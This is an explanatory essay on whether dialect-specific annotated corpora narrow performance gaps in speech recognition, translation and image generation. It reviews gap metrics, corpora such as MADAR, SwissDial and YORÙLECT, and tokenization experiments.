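# Do dialect-specific annotated corpora make language technology fairer across dialects?

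## Dialects, annotated corpora and the measurement of a performance gap

Speech recognisers, machine translators and the language models behind chatbots usually work better for the standard variety of a language than for its dialects. A common response is to build annotated dialect corpora, which are collections of text or speech to which people have added labels such as transcripts or translations. Teams have built them for Arabic varieties, Swiss German, Ecuadorian Spanish and many other dialects, expecting systems trained on them to serve dialect speakers better. Judging whether this works requires some terms from linguistics and machine learning, and a clear definition of a performance gap.

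### Standard varieties, dialects and diglossia

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or a social group. Calling a variety a dialect is not a judgment of its worth. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) define a standard dialect by the support it gets from governments and schools, rather than by its grammar or sound.

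Dialects vary greatly in how far they are from the standard language. Some speakers in the southern United States say "I might could help you with that", which other English speakers easily understand. Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, give an example from Marathi, a language of western India. "My name is Pushpak" is *maza nav Pushpak ahe* in the standard and *maa naav Pushpak haay* in the Samvedi dialect, with the same word order but reduced pronunciations. At the far extreme, speakers of the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese may not understand one another at all. Joshi and colleagues conclude that data for one dialect will not necessarily help with another.

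In some communities, people write one variety of a language and speak another. *Diglossia* (Ferguson, 1959) introduced its title word into English for this arrangement and took Arabic and Swiss German as two of the four defining cases. Children learn the everyday variety at home and the other at school. The community uses the school variety for lectures, newspapers and most other writing, but nobody uses it for ordinary conversation. Ferguson called the school variety "high" and the home variety "low", after their prestige.

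Arabic shows how strict the division can be, although whether its varieties are dialects of one language is disputed. The written verb for "see" is *ra'a*, while a Cairene in conversation says *shaf*. When a newspaper of Ferguson's day quoted someone who had said *shaf*, it printed *ra'a*. People in German-speaking Switzerland speak in dialect but write in standard German, according to Swissinfo's *English and other foreign languages on rise in Switzerland*, a report on official figures for 2023. The standard and dialect words there are mostly related forms, such as *klein* and *chly* for "small". The label "low" fits the Swiss case badly, since people of every class speak dialect among themselves.

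Diglossia makes it harder to collect written data on the everyday variety, because conversation is rarely written down and editors may convert what is written into the standard. Ferguson also found no settled spelling for the everyday variety in any of the four cases, so two people may write the same dialect word differently. The internet has made some written dialect available, and Kantharuban and colleagues point out that Arabic speakers often write their own dialects in casual messages online.

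Ferguson contrasted diglossia with the more common situation in which some region or social group speaks something close to the standard at home, as educated people in Tehran do with Persian. In such a country, a system that handles only the standard favours that group over other citizens. In Switzerland, the same system would work poorly for nearly every German-speaking family's conversations at home, but tolerably for all of them when they write.

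### Corpora for training and corpora for testing

The labels in an annotated corpus depend on the task, and may be transcripts, translations, grammatical tags or ratings of whether a text sounds pleased or angry. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes two speech corpora. LibriSpeech holds more than 1,000 hours of volunteers reading books aloud, paired with the text. CORAAL holds over 150 interviews with African American speakers, which researchers recorded and transcribed to study African American English (AAE).

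A corpus of this kind can be used to train a system or to test it. In training, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its output comes closer to the labels. In testing, an evaluator compares the labels with the system's output on material outside its training data. Testing can show that a recogniser fails Moroccan speakers, but someone still has to change the recogniser to improve it.

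Training data and test data are easy to confuse because people call both "a dialect dataset". *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) gathers existing datasets for 281 varieties and ten tasks into one benchmark, a shared set of tests. Two of its question-answering datasets, SD-QA and Belebele, have training data only in standard varieties and include the other varieties only in their test data. For dependency parsing, the task of working out which word in a sentence depends on which, the benchmark covers 37 varieties, but only 20 of them have training data.

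The design of a test corpus can also bias the measurement. LibriSpeech divides its speakers into "clean" and "other" halves based on how many errors a speech recogniser made on their recordings, with the lower-error speakers in "clean". That half also has better recordings and accents closer to US English. A developer who reports only the clean score is therefore reporting results for speakers whom an earlier recogniser already transcribed more accurately.

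### How systems learn, and how researchers score them

Most current systems learn in stages. The first is pretraining, a general stage that uses very large amounts of text or speech. Developers can later extend it with new material, which they call continual pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Meta pretrained its speech model XLS-R on many thousands of hours of recordings without transcripts, and Kantharuban and colleagues then tested versions fine-tuned on transcribed speech in particular languages. Fine-tuning on data from the dialect under test is usually called in-variety fine-tuning. Dialect corpora tend to be small compared with pretraining collections, and they are most often used for fine-tuning.

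Before a language model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into units, often pieces of words. The tokenizer's units come from a sample of text, and spellings common in that sample are likely to become single units. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gives the example of "building", which may be one unit, while "buildin'" may be split into "build", "in" and the apostrophe. The model would then receive the two spellings in different forms even though they mean the same thing.

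The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. An evaluator lines up the system's output with a human transcript, counts the words that the system replaced, added or left out, and divides by the number of words in the human transcript:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the reference transcript

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion. Those ten errors give a word error rate (WER) of 76.9%. Lower is better, and WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. For a dialect without settled spelling, the choice of reference transcript affects WER considerably. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that recognisers also differ in how far they convert German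 dialect speech into Standard German when transcribing it.

Many studies of dialect translation use BLEU, where higher is better. BLEU takes the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the machine's translation and calculates what proportion of each also occurs in a human reference translation. It then combines the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. Suppose the reference is "witness for the past" and the machine produces "witness of the past". Three of the four words match, but only one of the three pairs does ("the past"), and none of the longer runs match. A good translation that words things differently from the reference can therefore score badly. The same textbook's chapter on *Machine Translation* recommends a measure called chrF, which compares runs of characters and so gives partial credit for words that are nearly the same. It warns that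 such scores are best for comparing versions of a single system.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The dialect gap is the difference in a system's measured performance on the same task between a reference variety, usually the standard, and a dialect. Jurafsky and Martin list rough error rates from 2023–24 of 1.4% for the clean half of LibriSpeech, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, and 16.2% for the CORAAL interviews. The difference between the first and last rates is not a dialect gap, because a book read aloud is much easier to transcribe than unscripted talk. A fair comparison needs similar material in both varieties, ideally with the same content. One of Yang's datasets meets this condition by pairing tweets in AAE with versions that people rewrote in Standard American English.

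The right answer must also be the same in both varieties. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) distinguishes tasks about meaning, where a model should do equally well in Standard American English and AAE, from tasks about form, such as identifying a text's dialect.

The simplest measure is the absolute gap, the score on the standard minus the score on the dialect. Faisal and colleagues prefer a relative gap, which divides that difference by the score on the reference variety:

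G_t(u, v) = (S_t(u) − S_t(v)) / S_t(u)

Here S_t is the score of a system trained on variety t, u is the reference variety and v is the dialect. If a system fine-tuned on Standard German scores 80 on Standard German and 60 on Swiss German, the absolute gap is 20 points and the relative gap is 20/80, or 25%. If the scores were 40 and 20, the absolute gap would still be 20 points but the relative gap would be 50%, which fits the intuition that losing half of a poor service is worse than losing a quarter of a good one. A negative value means the system scores higher on the dialect than on the reference variety.

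For in-variety fine-tuning, where each variety gets its own system, the formula becomes:

G_in-variety(u, v) = (S_u(u) − S_v(v)) / S_u(u)

If a system trained on Swiss German scored 72 on Swiss German, and the Standard German system still scored 80 on its own variety, this gap would be 10%. Because the comparison now involves two systems, any difference in the size or quality of their training data affects the gap. A dialect with a small or carelessly made corpus can show a wider gap than when one system serves both varieties, as happened in some of DialectBench's tasks.

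Both formulas assume that a higher score is better. For an error rate E_t, the subtraction must be reversed, (E_t(v) − E_t(u)) / E_t(u), so that a positive gap still means worse service for the dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues express translation quality as a percentage of the best-scoring dialect's BLEU and speech recognition as a percentage increase in WER, so a positive correlation in one column of their results means the same as a negative correlation in another.

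Absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. If a new version of a speech recogniser cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% on the standard variety and from 30% to 18% on the dialect, the absolute gap narrows from 10 to 8 percentage points. The relative gap widens, because the dialect's error rate was 1.5 times the standard's and is now 1.8 times.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
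| Error rate, standard variety | 20% | 10% |
| Error rate, dialect | 30% | 18% |
| Absolute gap | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative gap in errors | 50% | 80% |
| Relative gap in accuracy (100 minus error rate) | 12.5% | 8.9% |

Errors per hundred words fell by 12 for dialect speakers and by 10 for standard speakers, so the absolute gap shrank. But the relative gap grew, because dialect speakers went from 1.5 times as many errors as standard speakers to 1.8 times as many. If one counts accuracy instead of errors, the relative gap shrinks, as the last row shows. All of these figures are correct. Someone who has to fix transcripts by hand will care most about the 12 errors saved, while someone competing against standard speakers who use the same tool may care more about the ratio. A gap can also disappear because results for standard speakers got worse, which benefits no one, so a claim that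 a corpus "narrowed the gap" means little without both groups' scores.

Averaging scores across varieties involves a similar choice. Faisal and colleagues report one average that gives every variety the same weight and another that weights each by its number of speakers. A system that serves a dialect of ten million people well and a dialect of ten thousand badly scores much higher on the weighted average. The gap measured in one language also can't be assumed to hold in others. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) summarizes earlier cross-language results as showing a gap that is real but highly variable, which calls for studying dialects one by one.

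### What people mean by unfair

Gap formulas capture one complaint, that dialect speakers get worse service when they speak or type as they normally do. Yang gave language models the same mathematics, algorithm, logic and planning problems in Standard American English and in African American English (AAE), about 300 in each. Every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the AAE versions.

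A system can also judge speakers unfavourably by their dialect, even when it processes their words correctly. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Valentin Hofmann and others in which the dialect of a text affected language models' assessments of the writer's employability or criminality. When a model makes unfavourable judgements from dialect alone, without any group being named, this is called covert dialect bias. For example, a recogniser might transcribe an AAE speaker's job interview without a mistake, and a language model might then rate the transcript lower than the same answers in the standard dialect. Some systems both perform worse for a dialect and judge its speakers unfavourably. A hate-speech filter that wrongly flags harmless posts in AAE is less accurate for the people who write them, and it also implies that they wrote hate speech.

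A chatbot may fully understand a question in Nigerian English but be unable to answer in that dialect. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap* found larger performance losses when systems translated into a dialect than when they translated out of one. In the tests described in *DialectLLM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, still struggled both to identify English dialects and to produce them. Not everyone wants a machine to reply in their own dialect, but *DiaLLM* (2026) argues that speakers "should have the option".

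Progress on one of these complaints may not bring progress on the others, and a corpus of transcripts directly addresses only the quality of service. Researchers also disagree about what causes the dialect gap, and therefore about how much any corpus can help. The missing-data view is that the gap exists mainly because too little dialect data is available for training. The model-design view is that tokenizers, architectures and training procedures cause much of the gap. The social view is that the gap and related harms result from the lower status societies give dialects and their speakers.

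## The view that dialects are served badly because data are missing

According to the missing-data view, a speech recogniser or translator learns from examples, so it does best on whatever those examples contain most of. The same applies to an image generator asked for a picture of a man selling brinjal, the ordinary Indian English word for eggplant. If the training captions often contain "eggplant" but rarely "brinjal", the model has almost nothing from which to learn that the two words mean the same thing. On this view, nobody need have intended any harm. The model works as designed but lacks examples, and the remedy is to supply them.

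Dialect examples have to be collected deliberately, because diglossia leaves little dialect writing and no settled spelling. The amount of data also varies greatly between Arabic dialects, according to *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition*, an article by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, about its own research. In *SwissDial*, Dogan-Schönberger, Mäder and Hofmann (2021) describe a similar shortage for Swiss German and conclude that it is causing Switzerland to fall behind in language technology.

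Missing dialect data cannot easily be generated by machine. One common method is back-translation, in which a program translates existing text into the language that lacks examples. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) considered this method and decided against it, partly because the language models it tried were poor at translating from Modern Standard Arabic into dialect. A model that has seen little dialect writes it badly, and its output makes poor training data. Better data requires dialect speakers, who have to be found and paid.

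This is a good argument, but it contains four claims that people often run together:

- Dialect data are scarce.
- Scarcity causes the dialect gap.
- Labelled data close the gap.
- Closing the gap makes the technology fair.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. A dialect may be rare in the training data, yet most of the errors may come from a tokenizer that splits its words badly. Scarcity during pretraining may cause a performance gap that a few thousand labelled sentences, added at the end, cannot repair. A system that works equally well for all dialects may still show covert dialect bias. Counting words can show whether data are scarce, but only an experiment that adds labelled data can show whether they help, and fair treatment must be tested separately.

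### Three attempts to make the data

In 2018 Houda Bouamor, Nizar Habash and nine colleagues published MADAR, short for Multi Arabic Dialect Applications and Resources. It is a parallel corpus, with the same sentences in several varieties, and each sentence is labelled with its translation. The MADAR Project covers the dialects of 25 cities, with versions in English, French and Modern Standard Arabic. *Arabic dialects*, a CASLS InterCom notice for language teachers, lists 2,000 sentences in all 25 city dialects and 12,000 in the dialects of Doha, Beirut, Cairo, Tunis and Rabat.

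The main reason to trust MADAR's quality is that professional translators produced it. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* gives this as a reason for relying on MADAR, released seven years earlier, for about 43,000 of its sentence pairs. But all of MADAR's sentences concern travel, so a translation system trained on them learns how people in Tunis ask for a hotel room but little about how they discuss other subjects, such as football.

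Newer Arabic corpora try to cover more than travel phrases. For *Alexandria* (2026), El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues worked with participants in cities across the Arab world to build translation data in several subject areas. The examples are conversational exchanges that vary in dialect and in the speakers' gender. *LQM* (2026) presents another new corpus, with 550 sentences for each of seven varieties (3,850 in all), drawn from transcripts of real conversation. Professional translators, with help from native speakers, translated the transcripts into Modern Standard Arabic and then into English. The team used the corpus to test translation in both directions for five of the varieties. They tested Jordanian and Yemeni only into English because they could not find native-speaker translators to check output in the dialect, a shortage that web crawling would not have solved.

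The size of a corpus can also overstate how much distinct text it contains. *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026) presents 57,600 sentence pairs "balanced across eight regional varieties", or 7,200 each. The team balanced them by upsampling, which usually means repeating examples from the smaller groups until they match the largest. Repetition gives a dialect more weight in training but adds no new words, so a corpus balanced this way may contain far less distinct text in one dialect than in another.

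To find out whether a gap has closed, someone has to score a system on the standard and the dialect, train it on the new data, and score it again. Translations alone can't show this, however many there are. MADAR makes the scoring easier because every city's version has the same content, but it only provides data for such an experiment.

SwissDial is smaller and richer. Dogan-Schönberger and colleagues at ETH Zürich chose eight dialects: Aargau, Bern, Basel, Graubünden, Lucerne, St. Gallen, Valais and Zürich. They collected Standard German sentences from news articles, Wikipedia and stories, and hired one native speaker per dialect to translate them and read the translations aloud. The corpus contains 23,195 dialect sentences and about 26 hours of clean recordings. Zürich has 4,065 sentences and the other dialects have about 2,700 each, with 2,528 sentences available in all eight. Each sentence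 has a topic label, and the team marked those containing English words.

Ordinary news sentences might have missed the words on which Swiss dialects differ most, so the team looked up lists of such words and searched Wikipedia for sentences containing their Standard German forms. These sentences make up about two fifths of those shared by all the dialects. However, the translators could skip any sentence that would have sounded artificial in dialect. This makes the corpus more natural but also removes the sentences where dialect and Standard German are hardest to match, which are presumably the ones a translator would handle worst.

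To validate SwissDial, the ETH team trained a speech synthesiser on 16 hours of Standard German and then fine-tuned it separately on each dialect. Fifteen native Swiss listeners rated ten utterances per dialect for naturalness and quality on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed between dialects, and the team suspected that this reflected the voices of the speakers, who were not professionals. Because each dialect had only one speaker, the effect of the dialect can't be separated from that of the speaker. The experiment showed that the data were clean enough to build a synthetic voice, but it did not measure how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes Swiss German, before or after training. The lack of an official spelling would have complicated the scoring.

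The Ecuadorian effort is older and much harder to assess. *Development and Verification of a Verbal Corpus Based on Natural Language* (2017) argues that language applications do not suit Ecuador because each region uses words from outside general Spanish. According to the abstract, the developers ran an identification algorithm over local literature to fill a new database, then checked the result quantitatively and qualitatively against an open-access corpus. The abstract calls the result the first corpus of its kind in the country. It gives no word count, labels or system scores, and no measure of any performance gap between Ecuadorian and other Spanish.

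That check could at best show that the new database contains words the other corpus lacks. This would be useful evidence on whether the data were missing, but it would not show whether an application trained on the database serves Ecuadorians any better. Local literature is also an odd source for a spoken dialect, since writers and editors choose how much dialect to include.

### The Spanish gap in 2026

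The Ecuadorian project was based on the assumption that Spanish systems fail speakers of regional varieties. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) tested this assumption for speech, using YouTube's automatic captions, which have a single Spanish setting for all countries. They uploaded about six and a half hours of recordings by 278 speakers from seven countries and territories and compared the captions with human transcripts.

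| Speakers | WER | WER ignoring capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico (women only) | 16% | 12.0% |
| Mexico | 18% | 15.5% |
| Peru | 20% | 12.6% |
| Chile | 22% | 13.8% |
| Colombia | 22% | 14.4% |
| Venezuela | 22% | 14.5% |
| Argentina | 24% | 15.4% |

Jimenez and Kern emphasise the first column of figures, in which Argentinians get 50% more errors than Puerto Rican women. But that column counts "Word" and "word" as different words. When capitalisation is ignored, most of the differences between groups disappear and the ranking changes. Mexico goes from second best to worst, and Peru has the lowest error rate of any country with speakers of both sexes. The likely reason is that the Mexican transcripts came in lowercase, so capitals added fewer errors for Mexican speakers than for the others.

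The audit's closest evidence about Ecuador comes from Peru. Andean Spanish is spoken from southern Colombia through Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia to northern Chile and Argentina, but Jimenez and Kern sorted speakers by country and had none from Ecuador or Bolivia. On this evidence, YouTube's captions work about as well for Peruvians as for anyone else. This is weak evidence about speakers from the Ecuadorian highlands, but it does not support the assumption that Andean speakers get the worst captions.

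Even the differences that remain may have little to do with dialect. The Mexican recordings are TEDx talks, while the others are mostly short scripted sentences read by volunteers. When Jimenez and Kern predicted the error rate from country alone, Peru and Puerto Rico had significantly lower error rates than Mexico. When they added the loudness of the recording, no country differed significantly from Mexico, and louder recordings had fewer errors. Their published regression tables have no term for Argentina, the country with the highest error rate in their main results.

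The design could also hide a real gap. The script for the other countries was originally Mexican, and native speakers of each variety adapted only a small part of it. The recordings therefore test accent more than local vocabulary or grammar, which the Ecuadorian developers saw as the source of the problem. The audit also leaves out Spain, so it compares national varieties with each other and not with the Castilian that schools and media often treat as standard.

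Jimenez and Kern suggest that Puerto Ricans may do well because their ties to the United States put more of their speech into YouTube's training data. This follows the same reasoning as the missing-data view, with more data explaining better results. It may be right, but they could not check it because they had no access to the training data.

### Counting dialect words in training data

In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) could check something close to it for programs that turn a written prompt into a picture or video. Each test pairs a prompt in Standard American English with one that differs in a single dialect word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". Speakers of the dialect confirmed that the two prompts meant the same thing. An automatic scorer then rated how well the output from each prompt matched the standard prompt. The drop in score from the standard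 output to the dialect output is the relative gap defined earlier.

To see whether the models had met the dialect words before, the team searched two large public collections, LAION-2B (pictures with captions) and mC4 (web text). For words with only one meaning, like "brinjal", they calculated how often the dialect word appears when a text uses either it or its standard equivalent:

dialect share = uses of the dialect word / (uses of the dialect word + uses of the standard word)

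Other dialect words also have a standard meaning. In African American English (AAE) "whip" can mean a car, but most captions containing the word will be about an actual whip. For these the team read examples and worked out how often the word carried its dialect meaning:

dialect-sense rate = uses in the dialect meaning / (uses in the dialect meaning + uses in the standard meaning)

The table shows the LAION-2B figures beside the drops for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator with two text encoders, one of which was trained on LAION data. The drops are for short prompts, which give the model little context.

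| English dialect | Dialect share | Dialect-sense rate | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 37% | 26% | 8% |
| African American | 9% | 3% | 23% |
| Singaporean | 7% | 0% | 22% |
| Indian | 3% | 0% | 39% |
| Chicano | 1% | 0% | 41% |

This is strong evidence that the words are scarce. In the examples it read, the team found no Chicano, Indian or Singaporean word with a double meaning used in its dialect sense. The scarcity also corresponds closely to the size of the drop, as the missing-data view predicts. The shares in mC4 are lower still, and Wan 2.1, a video generator whose text encoder was trained on mC4, had the largest overall drop of any model.

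The team treats 50% as balanced, but "brinjal" is unlikely to be as common as "eggplant" in a collection from the whole English-speaking web, so a low share does not by itself mean that anyone left Indian English out. Some developers do leave dialects out, however, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research on quality filters that can discard dialect text before training. The pattern across the five dialects is also only a correlation. British English has the most data and the smallest drop, but schools, broadcasters and dictionaries also support it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of missing data from that of low standing.

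The team also added the missing words, which is a better test of cause. In this type of image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers into a picture. Using their paired prompts, they trained the encoder of an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to produce the same numbers for "kicks" as it already produced for "sneakers". They added safeguards, including ordinary captions and prompts that use double-meaning words in their standard sense, so that the model would not lose the standard meanings of words like "whip".

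Training raised the average score on dialect prompts from 57.8 to 77.7. The score on standard prompts went from 77.9 to about 77.8, so the gap closed almost completely and standard speakers lost practically nothing. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card. A lack of examples does seem to have been the obstacle for these words, and a few thousand examples were enough to remove it. However, the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the result applies to a list of known words, not to everything an Indian or Chicano speaker might type.

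The same dialect prompts helped much less when the team used them to train the decoder, the part developers usually fine-tune. With the better of two methods, the dialect average reached only 63.5, while the standard average fell to about 68.6. The gap shrank from 20 points to 5, but more than half of the reduction came from worse pictures for standard prompts. The outcome therefore depended on which part of the model was trained on the data, as well as on having the data.

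### Yorùbá before and after

The most direct evidence for the view concerns Yorùbá, a language with about 47 million native speakers, most of them in Nigeria. In *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) built YORÙLECT, a corpus of Standard Yorùbá and three regional dialects, Ifè, Ìjèbú and Ìlàje. They took 1,506 standard sentences from Bible study manuals, news and TED talks and hired native-speaking linguists and translators to translate them into each dialect. They also recorded about three hours of speech in each of Standard Yorùbá, Ifè and Ìlàje. Unlike the SwissDial team, they then measured the gap between the standard and the dialects both before and after training.

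For text, they started with NLLB, a translation model from Meta that had already been trained on Standard Yorùbá. They fine-tuned it on all four varieties together, using about 800 sentences from each, and tested translation into English on 502 other sentences. The gaps below are based on their BLEU scores.

| | Standard | Ifè | Ìjèbú | Ìlàje |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU before | 16.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
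| BLEU after | 37.6 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 18.6 |
| Absolute gap before | – | 9.0 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Absolute gap after | – | 14.6 | 15.6 | 18.9 |
| Relative gap before | – | 54% | 56% | 65% |
| Relative gap after | – | 39% | 41% | 50% |

Fine-tuning on a corpus that two people per dialect translated in six to eight weeks roughly tripled every dialect's score. Ahia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning narrows the gap between the dialects and the standard, which is true in relative terms. In BLEU points, however, the gap widened for all three dialects, because the standard gained 21 points and the dialects gained 13 to 15.

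Missing data can hardly explain why the score for Standard Yorùbá rose from 16.5 to 37.6, because NLLB had already learned from that variety. The training and test sentences came from the same manuals, news articles and talks, so much of the improvement probably came from learning that material and its translators' phrasing. Some of the dialects' gain must have the same cause. Fine-tuning a model on the same number of sentences, all in Standard Yorùbá, would show how much, but Ahia and colleagues did not report such a test.

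They also tried two other mixtures. Fine-tuning on each variety alone gave scores 5 to 7 points lower than training on all four together, although the joint model also saw four times as many sentences. Then they added 10,000 more sentence pairs in Standard Yorùbá to the joint training. All four scores fell, even the standard's, which dropped by almost 6 points while the dialects' dropped by about 2. The relative gaps narrowed to 35–46%, but every group of speakers was worse off.

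Equal amounts of data did not produce equal results across the dialects. Ìlàje had as many training sentences as Ifè and Ìjèbú but scored lowest. Ahia and colleagues suspected that distance from the standard might matter, so they counted the character changes needed to turn each sentence into its standard form. Ìjèbú was further from the standard than Ìlàje but scored higher.

The speech results are more mixed. The word error rate of MMS, a recogniser from Meta, was 72.5% for the standard, 83.8% for Ìlàje and 85.4% for Ifè before training. After joint fine-tuning of the larger version, it was 55.7%, 63.9% and 74.0%. Ìlàje's gap with the standard narrowed from 11 points to 8, while Ifè's widened from 13 to 18 and also grew in relative terms. Errors fell for all three groups, but a transcript with more than half its words wrong is of little use. Ahia and colleagues expected more fine-tuning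 data to help close the gap, as the missing-data view would suggest, but a corpus of three hours per variety could not test this.

The gain for dialect speakers looks more solid when the small fine-tuned model is compared with Google Translate, which people could use at the time. As of June 2024, Google Translate scored 43.5 BLEU on the standard and between 12.7 and 18.2 on the dialects. The fine-tuned model scored higher on every dialect but lower on the standard. Native speakers who rated the translations also preferred the fine-tuned model's for Ifè and Ìjèbú, but they preferred Google's for Ìlàje, despite its lower BLEU score.

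These tests all measured how well systems serve dialect speakers, by checking whether the English was right, whether the transcript matched the speech, or whether the picture showed an eggplant. None examined how a system judges someone who writes in Ifè, so they leave open whether the results amount to fairness. Ahia and colleagues call for human evaluation of how such resources end up in the tools people use, and they warn that a system that produces faulty dialect may strike native speakers as biased or even insulting.

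## The view that the gap is built into the models

In the image-generator experiment, training the text encoder on a few thousand dialect prompts almost closed the gap, but training the decoder on them did much less. If the gap came only from missing data, it should not matter so much which part of the model is trained on the new data. According to the model-design view, it matters because models are designed in a way that suits the standard variety better than the dialects.

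This view has a modest version and a strong one. In the modest version, a model built around the standard dialect learns less from each dialect example than it could, so a corpus helps but is partly wasted. That is a reason to improve models as well as collect corpora. In the strong version, the gap stops shrinking after a certain amount of data, and closing it requires building models differently. If this version is right, much of the money for corpora is misspent.

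A supporter of the missing-data view can reply that tokenizers also come from data. A tokenizer trained on more Swiss German would have more Swiss German units. But developers fix the tokenizer before pretraining and rarely change it afterwards. A team that fine-tunes an existing model on a new dialect corpus therefore inherits a tokenizer built from data with little dialect text.

### One word in, three fragments out

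Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, illustrate the problem with a misspelling. A typical tokenizer keeps "coffee" as a single unit but splits "cofee" into "co", "fe" and "e". The model receives these units rather than the letters. For each unit, it looks up a vector, a long row of numbers adjusted during training. The vector for "coffee" reflects thousands of sentences about drinks and cafés, while the vectors for "co", "fe" and "e" reflect all the unrelated words in which those fragments occur.

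A reader can see that "cofee" is "coffee" with a letter missing, but the model receives it as three fragments and has to learn from examples that together they mean the same as the single unit it already has for "coffee". Learning this does not automatically help with another misspelled word, because its fragments will be different.

Dialect spellings cause the same problem. "Is it going to be sunny today?" is *Wird es heute sonnig?* in Standard German and *Isches hüt sunnig?* in Swiss German. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, point out that a German language model splits *sonnig* into "sonn" and "ig", but *sunnig* into "sun" and "nig", so changing one vowel changes both units. A voice assistant that has learned to associate "sonn" with weather questions may not recognise the Swiss version.

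Providers often charge by the token, so people who write in a variety that the tokenizer splits into more tokens also pay more for the same content. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), an overview of language models and non-standard language, calls this a "tokenization tax".

The amount of extra splitting varies widely between languages. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, used matched sentences to count units per word for Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Standard German averaged 1.78 and its dialects 1.88, while Italian averaged 1.82 and its dialects 2.14. Modern Standard Arabic averaged 5.43 and the Arabic dialects 5.46. Llama 2's tokenizer cuts all Arabic almost into single letters, so it can hardly split the dialects any further. Extra splitting therefore cannot explain why Llama 2 does worse on Arabic dialects than on Modern Standard Arabic.

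Heavier splitting also does not always go with worse results. In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) compared the number of units a text needs, relative to its English version, with models' scores on three tasks. When copying an answer out of a passage, two of the three models scored lower on varieties with more splitting. When identifying the dialect, the same two models scored higher on more heavily split texts, perhaps because unusual fragments are good clues to where a writer comes from. When sorting texts by topic, models' scores were more closely related to how easily the model could predict text in the variety, compared with English, than to splitting. That measure depends heavily on how much data a language has, so this result fits the missing-data view at least as well.

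Speech models avoid the text tokenizer. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* trained text and speech models to recognise requests such as setting a reminder, using only Standard German examples, and then tested them on Bavarian. The text models were clearly better on Standard German, but this mostly reversed on Bavarian, and speech models that had also been trained to transcribe did best. Available records give no sign that those speech models' training data included dialect. This is good evidence that written input makes the gap worse. However, the only text model pretrained on some Bavarian text also did well on Bavarian. It had a tokenizer like the others, so some exposure seems to have made up for the way the tokenizer splits dialect words. The Bavarian recordings also all came from one speaker, who translated the sentences as well.

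### Nine artificial dialects

Real dialects differ from the standard in spelling, grammar and vocabulary all at once, which makes it hard to tell which differences a model can learn from more data. In their 2024 paper, Srivastava and Chiang separated them by making nine changes to English Wikipedia text, one at a time:

- They swapped consonants that differ only in voicing, such as *p* and *b*, so that "boots" became "poodz".
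- They replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, giving "cpput".
- They kept the spelling but removed a random half of the tokenizer's units, so that "boots" might become "boot" and "s".
- They kept the spelling but made every letter its own unit.
- They turned words into Pig Latin, giving "ootsbay".
- They dropped grammatical endings, giving "boot".
- They exchanged prefixes and suffixes, so that "nonsense" became "absense".
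- They replaced words with more specific ones, such as "buskin" for "boot".
- They replaced words with their opposites.

They then fine-tuned two Google models on the altered text. BERT had been trained on English and mBERT on many languages. The fine-tuning sets had 264, 2,641 or 26,415 sentences. In each of 931 test sentences, they hid one word that all nine changes affected and had the model fill it in. The score is the percentage of hidden units the model got right on its first guess. BERT's scores are below, where 0 sentences means no fine-tuning.

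| Change to the text | 0 | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
| Consonants swapped by sound | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Alphabet shifted by one letter | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Units removed at random | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Every letter a separate unit | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Pig Latin | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| Endings dropped | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
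| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| More specific words | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Opposites | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

More data helped less with changes in spelling than with changes in meaning. The last tenfold increase raised the score by only 3.5 points, to 18.8, with swapped consonants, but by 10.5 points with opposites and 20 with more specific words. The pattern is stronger for mBERT, which went from 2.6 to 13.2 on swapped consonants but from 1.1 to 33.6 on opposites, almost as high as the 34.4 it reached after the same amount of fine-tuning on unchanged text.

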